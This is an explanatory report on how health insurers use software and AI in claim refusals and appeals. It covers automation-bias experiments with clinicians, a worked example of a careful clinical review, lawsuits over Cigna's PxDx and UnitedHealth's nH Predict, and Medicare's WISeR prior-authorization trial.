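The obvious way to estimate *p* is to train a model on past appeals and their outcomes. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, which Mike Gartner published in 2025, includes the best public attempt. Gartner removed text that revealed the outcome from 73,987 descriptions of external appeals in New York and California, then trained models to predict whether the outside reviewer would reverse the refusal. The most accurate model was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing "upheld". The models were small and were given only a short description of each case, so a current model with the full file would very probably do better.

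Better predictions of which appeals are likely to succeed wouldn't solve the main problem, which is identifying the appeals that deserve to. Gartner makes this distinction. His models predict likely success because the records contain reviewers' actual decisions, including their mistakes and biases. He advises against treating the predictions as the appropriate outcomes, and lists using the models as "semi-automated appeal reviewers" among possible misuses.

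Suppose an insurer's reviewers used to believe that normal test results prove a patient no longer needs her biologic. In 100 appeals like Ruth's, they reversed two refusals, when a careful review would have reversed 30. A model trained on those decisions estimates a 2 percent chance of success. If the insurer treats this as *p* and uses the 3.6 percent threshold, it won't send Ruth's appeal to a clinician. The software upholds the refusal, and her case enters the next training set as another failed appeal.

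The records are also a skewed sample. Gartner's records cover only people who took their appeal to an outside reviewer, mostly over 50 and commercially insured. They contain little about patients who gave up earlier, and poorer patients are among those least likely to contest a refusal.

A model may also rely on facts that have nothing to do with medicine. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a system that predicts initial refusals rather than appeals. In one example, the most effective way to lower a claim's predicted risk of refusal, from 79.8 to 7.2 percent, was to cut its processing time to the normal range. Slow processing may be a sign that the insurer already doubted the claim, and speeding it up would not make the treatment more necessary.

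Past outcomes are still useful for identifying appeals that are likely to succeed, which clinicians should review sooner, but a low predicted chance of success should never prevent a review. Gartner reports that outside reviewers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed refusals of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, in California's state-regulated commercial plans. This pattern gives an insurer good reason to send such appeals to a clinician at once, and Gartner suggests that regulators could set shorter deadlines for appeals that are likely to succeed. To estimate *p*, the insurer needs cases that clinicians have reviewed afresh, including a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

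### Reviewer numbers and deadlines

Once the criteria are fixed, the insurer can calculate from the workload how many reviewers it needs. Suppose the triggers catch 3,500 of its 10,000 appeals and the score adds another 1,000. If 1,000 of these 4,500 files take two hours each and the rest take half an hour, the year's work is 3,750 hours. With 1,400 hours for casework per full-time reviewer, the insurer would need 2.7 reviewers who were never idle. It should plan for more, because appeals arrive unevenly and queues grow quickly when everyone is fully booked. If reviewers spend four-fifths of those hours on cases, it needs between three and four. They also have to cover gastroenterology, neurology and any other specialties the appeals involve, so a pool of part-time specialists will usually work better than four full-time generalists.

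Saketos and colleagues include the queue in *c*, the cost of each review. In a simple version of their model, where the experts finish at most one case at a time, the total waiting cost rises roughly with the square of the queue's length, so the total for 40 cases is nearly four times the total for 20. As the queue grows, *c* rises and the system becomes less likely to send further cases for review. When the queue is full, the system accepts the software's answer.

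That is sensible for routine questions to a chatbot, but in appeals it would let an insurer reduce the number of reviews by employing too few reviewers. The insurer should therefore calculate *c* for a properly staffed queue and keep it fixed, and the triggers should apply however long the queue is. If there are too many cases, the insurer can hire temporary reviewers or approve some cases for a limited period, but it should not let software uphold a refusal because the clinicians are busy.

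Legal deadlines run from the date of the appeal, but harm to a chronically ill patient often starts on a different date. Ruth's insurer in Maryland has six weeks to decide. If her next dose is due in five weeks and the pharmacy needs one week to deliver it, her review should be due by the end of week four to prevent a gap in treatment. That time has to include the ten working days for finding missing records. Reviewers should take rapidly declining patients first, then other cases in order of these due dates rather than order of arrival. If the insurer can't meet that deadline for Ruth, it can pay for one more dose and finish the review afterwards.

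## Carrying out the clinical review

When an appeal reaches a clinician, the file usually contains the insurer's refusal and a first reviewer's reasons for it, and it may also contain a summary and recommendation generated by software. A reviewer who reads this material first will tend to ask whether the refusal is defensible, which is a lower standard than whether it is right. In the steps below, the reviewer therefore forms a view of the case before reading it, and then compares the two.

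| Step | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check expertise and independence | A reviewer who doesn't know the disease, or who is defending an earlier decision | Several days, if the right person is busy |
| 2. Read the original records | Facts that a summary leaves out | Half an hour to two hours |
| 3. Write down a provisional view | Adopting the machine's answer without noticing | Five minutes |
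| 4. Open the machine's output | Facts that the reviewer missed | Some reviewers will abandon a right answer for a wrong one |
| 5. Ask the treating clinician about conflicting facts | A decision that rests on a misreading | A phone call, and perhaps two days of waiting |
| 6. Decide | A compromise with no clinical basis, such as three months of a drug instead of twelve | The reviewer has to answer for a close call |
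| 7. Write reasons | A refusal that ignores what the patient sent in | Twenty minutes |

The times are illustrative. Ruth's reviewer, an invented gastroenterologist called Dr Owen, needs to know from the start which criterion the insurer says she fails, so he knows what to look for. He can leave the first reviewer's argument until step 4.

### Choosing the reviewer

Dr Owen first confirms that he took no part in the refusal, doesn't report to anyone who did, and has the qualifications the law requires for Ruth's type of plan. He should also consider when he last treated someone with Crohn's disease, because a licensed doctor who left practice ten years ago may not know how specialists now use these drugs.

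A specialist is the better choice when the appeal depends on one disease. Dr Owen can see at once why azathioprine is unsafe for Ruth and why her normal stool tests don't count against renewal. A generalist is better for someone whose arthritis, depression and poor sleep together prevent him from working, because a rheumatologist might correctly find the arthritis moderate and not consider the other conditions. If a case needs both kinds of knowledge, the generalist can send a specialist one written question and then decide the case, which costs much less than two full reviews.

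Experience also seems to give some protection against bad machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections, where the AI misled medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience least. Both studies compare junior and senior people in the same work, so they are better evidence for choosing an experienced reviewer than for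 choosing a specialist.

The reviewer's profession should also suit the question in dispute. A pharmacist is well placed to work out from old prescriptions whether a patient took a drug long enough for it to count as having failed, and an occupational therapist is well placed to judge how someone manages on a bad day. Where the law requires a physician to decide, the physician can rely on the therapist's findings and should explain any departure from them in writing. It is sensible to let a nurse or pharmacist approve an appeal alone but to reserve refusals for someone qualified in the question that decides the case.

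In an experiment relevant to nurse reviewers, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*) recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and 9 who said they were physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation, and the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. They also rejected 16 percent of the right ones. The study included too few physicians to show whether nurses are easier to mislead than doctors.

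### Reading the original records

Dr Owen opens the surgical report, the colonoscopy reports, the dated test results, the letters explaining why Ruth stopped earlier drugs, and her own statement. He can search for each item on the list of facts that a chronic illness file should contain, rather than read every page. A word search or an automated index of the documents is acceptable at this stage because he still chooses what to read and judges what it means.

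These records have gaps too. Insurers lack direct access to patients' records and, according to Stanford Health Policy, rely on summaries often prepared by non-clinical staff at the doctor's office. Software may also have drafted the doctor's note. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* examined software that drafts notes from consultations and found that these tools most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. Psychosocial context and reported symptoms make up much of the evidence about living with a long illness. If a recent clinic note doesn't mention fatigue, Dr Owen can't infer that Ruth has none.

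People are poor at noticing what a summary lacks, so a reviewer who reads the machine summary first and then checks it against the records would save time but may miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions that researchers had planted in AI-written notes. In another study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 percent of omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. The 50.4 percent figure is very uncertain because it appears to come from *CARE* (2026), whose reader study had only three clinicians.

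### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained in how these systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

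The group given erroneous advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. It chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1 percent of cases, against 90.5 percent. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice, so the harm in the other three was probably larger. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Training was not enough to prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

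Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

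Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the physician had been right and the AI wrong. When physicians saw no support in the cited sources, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the AI, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some of the gap may arise because plausible errors are more likely to come with sources that seem to support them.

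The same mistake could easily happen with Ruth's file if a summary listed her as having no active disease and linked to a genuine stool test taken while she was on the drug.

Other studies found much less harm. In a randomised crossover trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2 percent). But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists adopted its error in about a tenth of those cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also in pathology, found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* detected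 no sign that doctors in a randomised trial had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

The harm from automation bias therefore depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. An insurer that hasn't measured its software's error rate can't tell whether its reviewers are in the same position as the lung pathologists or the physicians in Pakistan.

None of these experiments involved an appeal. An appeal reviewer has a letter from the patient or her doctor disputing the refusal, which should make an error easier to spot, and may have more time than the physicians in Pakistan, who had about twelve minutes per case. Other differences could make errors harder to catch. The software's advice may suit the company that pays the reviewer, and the error may be a missing fact, whereas a diagnostic test case normally includes everything needed to solve it. Appeal reviewers probably also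 tend to follow wrong advice, but the size of the effect may differ.

### Testing the remedies

Steps 3 and 4 assume that reviewers are harder to mislead once they have committed to a view. The evidence is mixed. Chanda's physicians all answered before they saw the AI, and many still gave up correct answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants also answered first, but their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

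A trial that directly tested the order did not support delaying the AI's analysis until physicians had done their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after their own. The AI-first group scored 85 percent and the AI-second group 82 percent, a difference that could be chance, while physicians without AI scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group. But the researchers hadn't planted errors in the AI's analysis, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The trial doesn't show which order is best when the advice is wrong.

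Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's diagnoses were closer to a physician's when it had been given them first. Its list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it produced its list before the physician. The insurer's software should therefore produce its output before Dr Owen records his view, but show it to him only afterwards.

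Reminding clinicians of their responsibility when they disagree with the AI looks more promising. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, then showed them advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who had read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 percent of the time, almost the same as the control group's 59.2 percent. Those reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI were right 71.7 percent of the time. They also changed their answers more often than the control group, so some of the gain may come from accepting good advice rather than resisting bad advice. Each group had only 24 physicians.

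Warnings about doubtful advice can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An insurer could copy this design cheaply, but it would miss some kinds of error. If nobody obtained the letter about Ruth's pancreatitis, all the models would lack it, and the light could still be green.

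Some remedies have failed, or have prevented some errors while leaving others uncorrected. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three techniques for forcing deliberate thought did not reduce bias from AI advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, which did not test clinicians, people followed advice less when it appeared only after a disagreement. They kept more of their right answers but often kept their wrong ones too. Overall performance did not change significantly.

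Forced steps also annoy the people who have to take them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier work, users often found the designs that best reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. A tired reviewer may type the same sentence into every box.

A provisional view is still worth recording because it takes little time. In Everett's trial, physicians took about a minute longer per case when they gave their assessment before seeing the software's. The record also provides evidence of whether the software changed the reviewer's mind, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. If Dr Owen moves from approval to refusal after step 4, he should name the document that persuaded him and confirm that he has opened it.

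### Whether reviewers should see a machine summary

Mello and colleagues propose keeping AI-curated summaries and recommendations of refusal away from reviewers of complex requests, which would remove step 4 altogether. Their analysis appeared in *Health Affairs* in January 2026, and the related policy brief calls the present arrangement a "toothless human-in-the-loop". Reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to challenge a recommendation, and Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow it. The researchers also want insurers to apply the strictest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly indicate that a request doesn't qualify.

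The proposal is based more on a plausible mechanism than on measured harm in insurance. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that the researchers think it would be useful to know how much time people spend on files that insurers end up denying, but insurers have not shared that figure.

The argument against a ban is that hurried readers also miss things, and a good summary can include what they miss. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, found that the software prompted major changes in 194 encounters, or 13 percent. In one, a clinician had assessed a child for cough and abdominal pain. After the software flagged chronic soiling, the clinician examined the child, diagnosed the problem and started treatment.

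AI summaries also compare fairly well with human work. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a primary care record above a clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it omitted less. Verma and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, with or without a summary that listed its sources. Accuracy was similar with the summary (86.7 percent) and without it (88.1 percent), as was the time taken (9.5 and 10.3 minutes).

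Verma's physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5 percent of the questions overall, but for only 27.6 percent of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. This caution makes sense in appeals, because the reason a patient can't take a drug often decides a step therapy dispute. In the comparison with clinicians, one AI summary correctly recorded that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug, but the reason it gave, "due to worsening control", was made up. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test hadn't been done yet.

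Mello and colleagues have the stronger argument about recommendations to refuse, since a reviewer can find the facts without them. A total ban on summaries seems too strict if the reviewer reads the records first. A summary used at step 4 can help Dr Owen catch a test result he overlooked. It doesn't save him any reading time, so insurers that bought the software to speed up reviews will dislike this.

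The reviewer can rely on the summary to locate a document, or for an undisputed fact that supports approval. If a fact supports a refusal, he should read it in the original document. An insurer could also adapt the omission detector that Lin and colleagues built for hospital summaries, and run it on the reviewer's notes to flag important passages that he hasn't mentioned. Nobody appears to have tested this in appeals.

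### Speaking to the treating clinician

Some refusals stand for weeks because nobody makes a phone call. *AI Use in Prior Authorization* (Kannry, Koski and Toscos, 2026) describes a scenario in which an 86-year-old woman's motorised wheelchair breaks. A largely automated process refuses a new one because she hasn't had physiotherapy in five years and there is no evidence she has tried a cane or walker. The request is later refused again on the grounds that she already has a wheelchair. Her doctor finally speaks to a person and gets approval immediately, but by then she has fallen and broken her hip.

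Dr Owen should call the treating clinician when two facts conflict or when a missing fact could change the result. A specific question works best, such as "Why did she stop azathioprine after six weeks?" If he is leaning towards refusal, he should also explain why and ask what he has missed. An unanswered call is not evidence against the patient, since clinics are busy. He can also try the clinic's nurse or Ruth herself, who is the best source on how she manages at home.

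The reviewer should weigh each of the treating clinician's answers according to what kind of statement it is. Ruth's gastroenterologist saw the ulcers during the colonoscopy, so Dr Owen, who did not, should accept that observation unless another record contradicts it. A forecast that she will relapse without the drug also deserves weight, because the gastroenterologist has watched her illness for years, but Dr Owen can test it against what happened when she missed a dose. The bare statement that the drug is "medically necessary" adds little, because Dr Owen has to decide that question himself.

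The treating clinician has an interest in approval. Doctors want their patients to get care and want to avoid angry conversations, and some clinics earn money by administering the drug they request. But the company that pays Dr Owen saves money when he refuses. These interests don't show that either doctor is wrong. It helps to give more weight to records from before the dispute than to a letter written for the appeal, and to check the letter's factual claims against those records. A polished letter drafted by a language model may still be accurate.

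### Deciding and giving reasons

Dr Owen now applies the criterion to the facts he has established. If his answer differs from his provisional view, he writes down what changed his mind. If the case is close, he can ask for a second opinion, and he should tell the second clinician the question but not his own answer. Approving a shorter period just to settle a close case would leave Ruth with another renewal to fight in three months.

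A refusal has to answer the evidence the patient sent in. Ruth can't tell from "The records do not support medical necessity" whether anyone read her letter. Suppose the insurer had asked her to switch to a biosimilar and Dr Owen agreed with the insurer. He could accept in writing that azathioprine inflamed her pancreas, but explain that this doesn't rule out the biosimilar, which works differently. She may still disagree, but she and her gastroenterologist would know what evidence an external reviewer would need, such as a previous bad reaction to that biosimilar. Software can turn his reasons into a readable letter, provided he writes them first.

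### A model record for Ruth's appeal

In this invented record, the insurer has refused to renew Ruth's biologic because her file does not show that she has active disease or that a cheaper drug has failed.

| Entry | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the drug working, and has a cheaper one failed or proved unsafe? |
| Reviewer | Gastroenterologist who treats Crohn's disease every week. No part in the refusal, no reporting line to anyone who had one, and the same fee whatever the result |
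| Records read | Surgical report, two colonoscopy reports, three years of stool tests, letters from her former specialist, and Ruth's statement. Time: 55 minutes |
| Records missing | Pharmacy claims from her former employer's plan. The specialist's letters cover the same period |
| Provisional view | Approve. Azathioprine inflamed her pancreas and methotrexate failed after seven months. Her bowel lining healed on the current drug. Uncertain point: an infection might explain why her stool marker rose from 60 to 900 after a late dose |
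| Machine output, opened afterwards | Recommends refusal for "no active disease". Gives no reason for stopping azathioprine. Lists an infection test that the reviewer had missed |
| Effect on the view | None on the result. The reviewer opened the infection test, which was negative and dated from the same week as the high marker |
| Call to treating clinician | Asked whether the marker fell after treatment resumed. The clinic sent a result of 80, taken ten weeks later |
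| Decision | Approve the same drug and dose for twelve months |
| What could have changed it | An infection would have weakened the evidence from the late dose, but the two earlier drugs would still have met the step therapy rule |

The insurer then writes to Ruth:

> We have approved your medicine for twelve months. We refused it earlier because your recent tests were normal and our file did not show that you had tried a cheaper drug. Your specialist's letters show that azathioprine inflamed your pancreas and that methotrexate did not control your disease. Your tests became abnormal when one dose was late and improved after you restarted treatment, so we accept that the medicine is keeping you well.

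## How clinical review becomes a formality

Dr Owen spent 55 minutes on Ruth's records and then called her clinic. If he had spent five seconds signing a refusal drafted by software, Ruth would have received a letter with a physician's name on it and couldn't have known that he hadn't read her file. In four US cases, patients, reporters or officials have accused companies of refusing care with little or no clinical judgement. All four concern first refusals, but reviewers can face the same pressures on appeal.

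### Cigna's batches

The insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for care that patients have already received. The program compares the billed procedure with the diagnosis code. If the pairing doesn't match Cigna's list, the program marks the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signs off.

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. The two organisations cited internal records showing that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is the same average as a doctor who signs a batch of 50 in one minute.

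Cigna answered that PxDx is simple sorting software for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the check comes after treatment. This is a reasonable defence if a plan only pays for certain pairs of codes, because a doctor would have nothing to add. It is weaker if the decision depends on clinical details missing from the code. Suppose a laboratory bills for Ruth's vitamin D test under the code for tiredness, and the software marks it for refusal. A doctor who opened her records would find two good reasons for the test within minutes. Steroids have thinned her bones, and part of her small bowel is missing. If Ruth has to pay the bill, she may skip the test next year.

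Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (September 2026) that the plaintiffs put the rate of refusals at about one a second and that Cigna is still fighting the suit.

### UMR's bulk refusals

In 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for employers who fund their own health plans. The department alleged that UMR denied claims in bulk, including claims for urine drug tests, without judging whether each test was medically necessary. People who take opioids for chronic pain may need this test several times a year, so a blanket rule can lead to repeated denials for the same patient.

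KFF notes that the process allegedly involved no human review and may not have used AI either. The federal rules for employer plans don't require a clinician to review a first refusal, so the department couldn't base its case only on the lack of a clinician's review. It relied instead on the rules for handling claims, UMR's duty to act in the members' interests, and the terms of the plans. If a plan promises to pay for medically necessary care, its administrator has to find out whether the care was necessary.

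UMR agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate people whose claims the company had wrongly refused. No court ruled on whether the practice was lawful.

### How nH Predict works

Another UnitedHealth company, naviHealth, manages post-hospital care for Medicare Advantage plans, including UnitedHealth's own and Humana's. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility.

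Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 and Humana a month later, alleging that the companies let this estimate replace physicians' judgement about when to stop paying. The lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. Potter reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

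UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, who can approve more days of care but can't refuse them. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, called medical directors. The company says only these physicians refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

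But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. The prediction could therefore influence refusals even if no physician sees it. Suppose it predicts a 17-day stay for a woman with MS who has broken her hip, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. If her illness slows her recovery, her file may reach a physician just as she falls behind the typical patient. With a later review date, nobody would have questioned her stay that week. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway and that coordinators use clinical judgement to set the schedule.

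The pressure on coordinators may matter more than the software. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. A coordinator who let one patient stay longer than predicted would then need another to leave early.

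UnitedHealth itself says that the prediction helps set review dates, and journalists have reported that staff had to keep close to it. The claim that it replaced physicians is still only an allegation. In Becker's *States consider crackdowns on AI in prior authorization* (2025), a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, describes the tool as a guide for families and providers. Humana's spokesperson says that the company keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI. That doesn't show much about whether the review is more than a formality, since Cigna also had doctors in the loop.

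### The 90 percent error rate and the Senate's figures

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, which Potter explains is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* reports the same two figures from the suit against Humana.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 refusals. At those rates, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. If every reversal corrects a mistake, at least 180 refusals were wrong, but the 99,800 that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, though it is probably below 90 percent because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 90 percent reversal rate also measures refusals rather than predictions, so it doesn't show how often nH Predict misjudges a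 patient's stay.

There is also some reason to doubt the 0.2 percent figure. Potter reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of refused prior authorization requests, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Refusing prior authorization is different from ending a nursing home stay, but 12 percent is 60 times as high. Whatever the true rate, an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to re-examine similar refusals that nobody appealed.

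In October 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported another warning sign, a rise in the share of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) requests that UnitedHealthcare refused, from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. A magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the report as relevant to the lawsuit in her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She noted that refusals more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

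The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it. The percentages are for approval before admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays that have already begun. They also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. And 2020 is a low starting point, because many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic.

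### Court rulings in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) adds that he excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process first because waiting could irreparably harm many patients.

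The remaining dispute is therefore about whether physicians really made the decisions. The plaintiffs could win without proving that any refusal was medically wrong, and could lose even if many were.

UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs' own care, and the court refused in September 2025. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on several subjects:

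- what nH Predict's developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on post-acute care from buying naviHealth
- performance, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- oversight of nH Predict by the company's AI Review Board

UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, the data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, so the plaintiffs' experts may be unable to test its accuracy. But the staff records are better evidence on the central question of whether physicians felt free to disagree with a prediction, which source code can't show. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company got an extra month to produce the documents.

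The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) describes why this defence matters: one of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for a review process they didn't get.

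The Humana case has gone somewhat better for the plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that claims of fraud and unjust enrichment survived alongside the contract and good-faith claims. According to Mealey’s (2025), the judge reasoned that Medicare law doesn't override the claims because they mostly concern whether the contract permits AI in claims review. The case was still at the scheduling stage in July 2026, according to the list of filings in Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc*.

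### The clinician's part in WISeR

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It runs through 2031 and covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Private contractors use AI to help review requests for approval. Innovaccer and Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026) describes how AI is used in Ohio to find specific information in the charts that clinics submit.

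CMS had sensible reasons for choosing these services. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026), a physician's commentary, describes them as typically elective, with published coverage criteria and a history of suspected fraud or waste. But many of the patients have been ill for years. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had a spinal injection every three months for several years. This year he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection, because he learned during a trip in February that he now needed approval and had to go back about a month later.

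Under WISeR, software can't refuse a request by itself. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". The contractor employs that clinician, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. Confirming is a weaker task than Dr Owen's, because the reviewer starts from a refusal and looks for reasons to accept it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some reviewers will accept a wrong refusal.

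Bair similarly argues that, across the whole workflow, software that extracts facts and flags missing ones can become the "default gatekeeper" even though a clinician decides. He wants contractors to disclose whether their AI extracts facts, sorts requests or recommends a result. He also proposes a "denial trace" for each refusal that would record the exact criterion, the missing evidence, any exception that applies to the patient, and the reviewer's attestation. For a chronic illness, the exceptions would include the failure of earlier treatments and a stable response to the current one.

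A patient can't directly appeal a refused request. The clinic can resubmit it as often as it likes and ask for a call with a reviewing clinician each time. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the clinic can appeal only after it has provided the treatment, submitted a claim and had it denied. A clinic might risk going unpaid for an injection, but probably not for an expensive implant.

### How WISeR pays its contractors

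For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the contractor a share of the average amount Medicare would have spent on the service. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) contrasts this with Medicare's regular regional contractors, who are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

CMS has built in several safeguards. A contractor loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. It gets only one payment per patient for each service and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract for poor performance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its WISeR records and published about 1,000 pages of them. In those records, EFF (2026) found that low quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

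A small reduction can still matter because it applies to all of the contractor's payments. In this invented example, a contractor earns $500 for each refusal that stands, and clinics overturn one in five wrong refusals.

| | No wrong refusals | 100 wrong refusals | 300 wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 900 | 900 | 900 |
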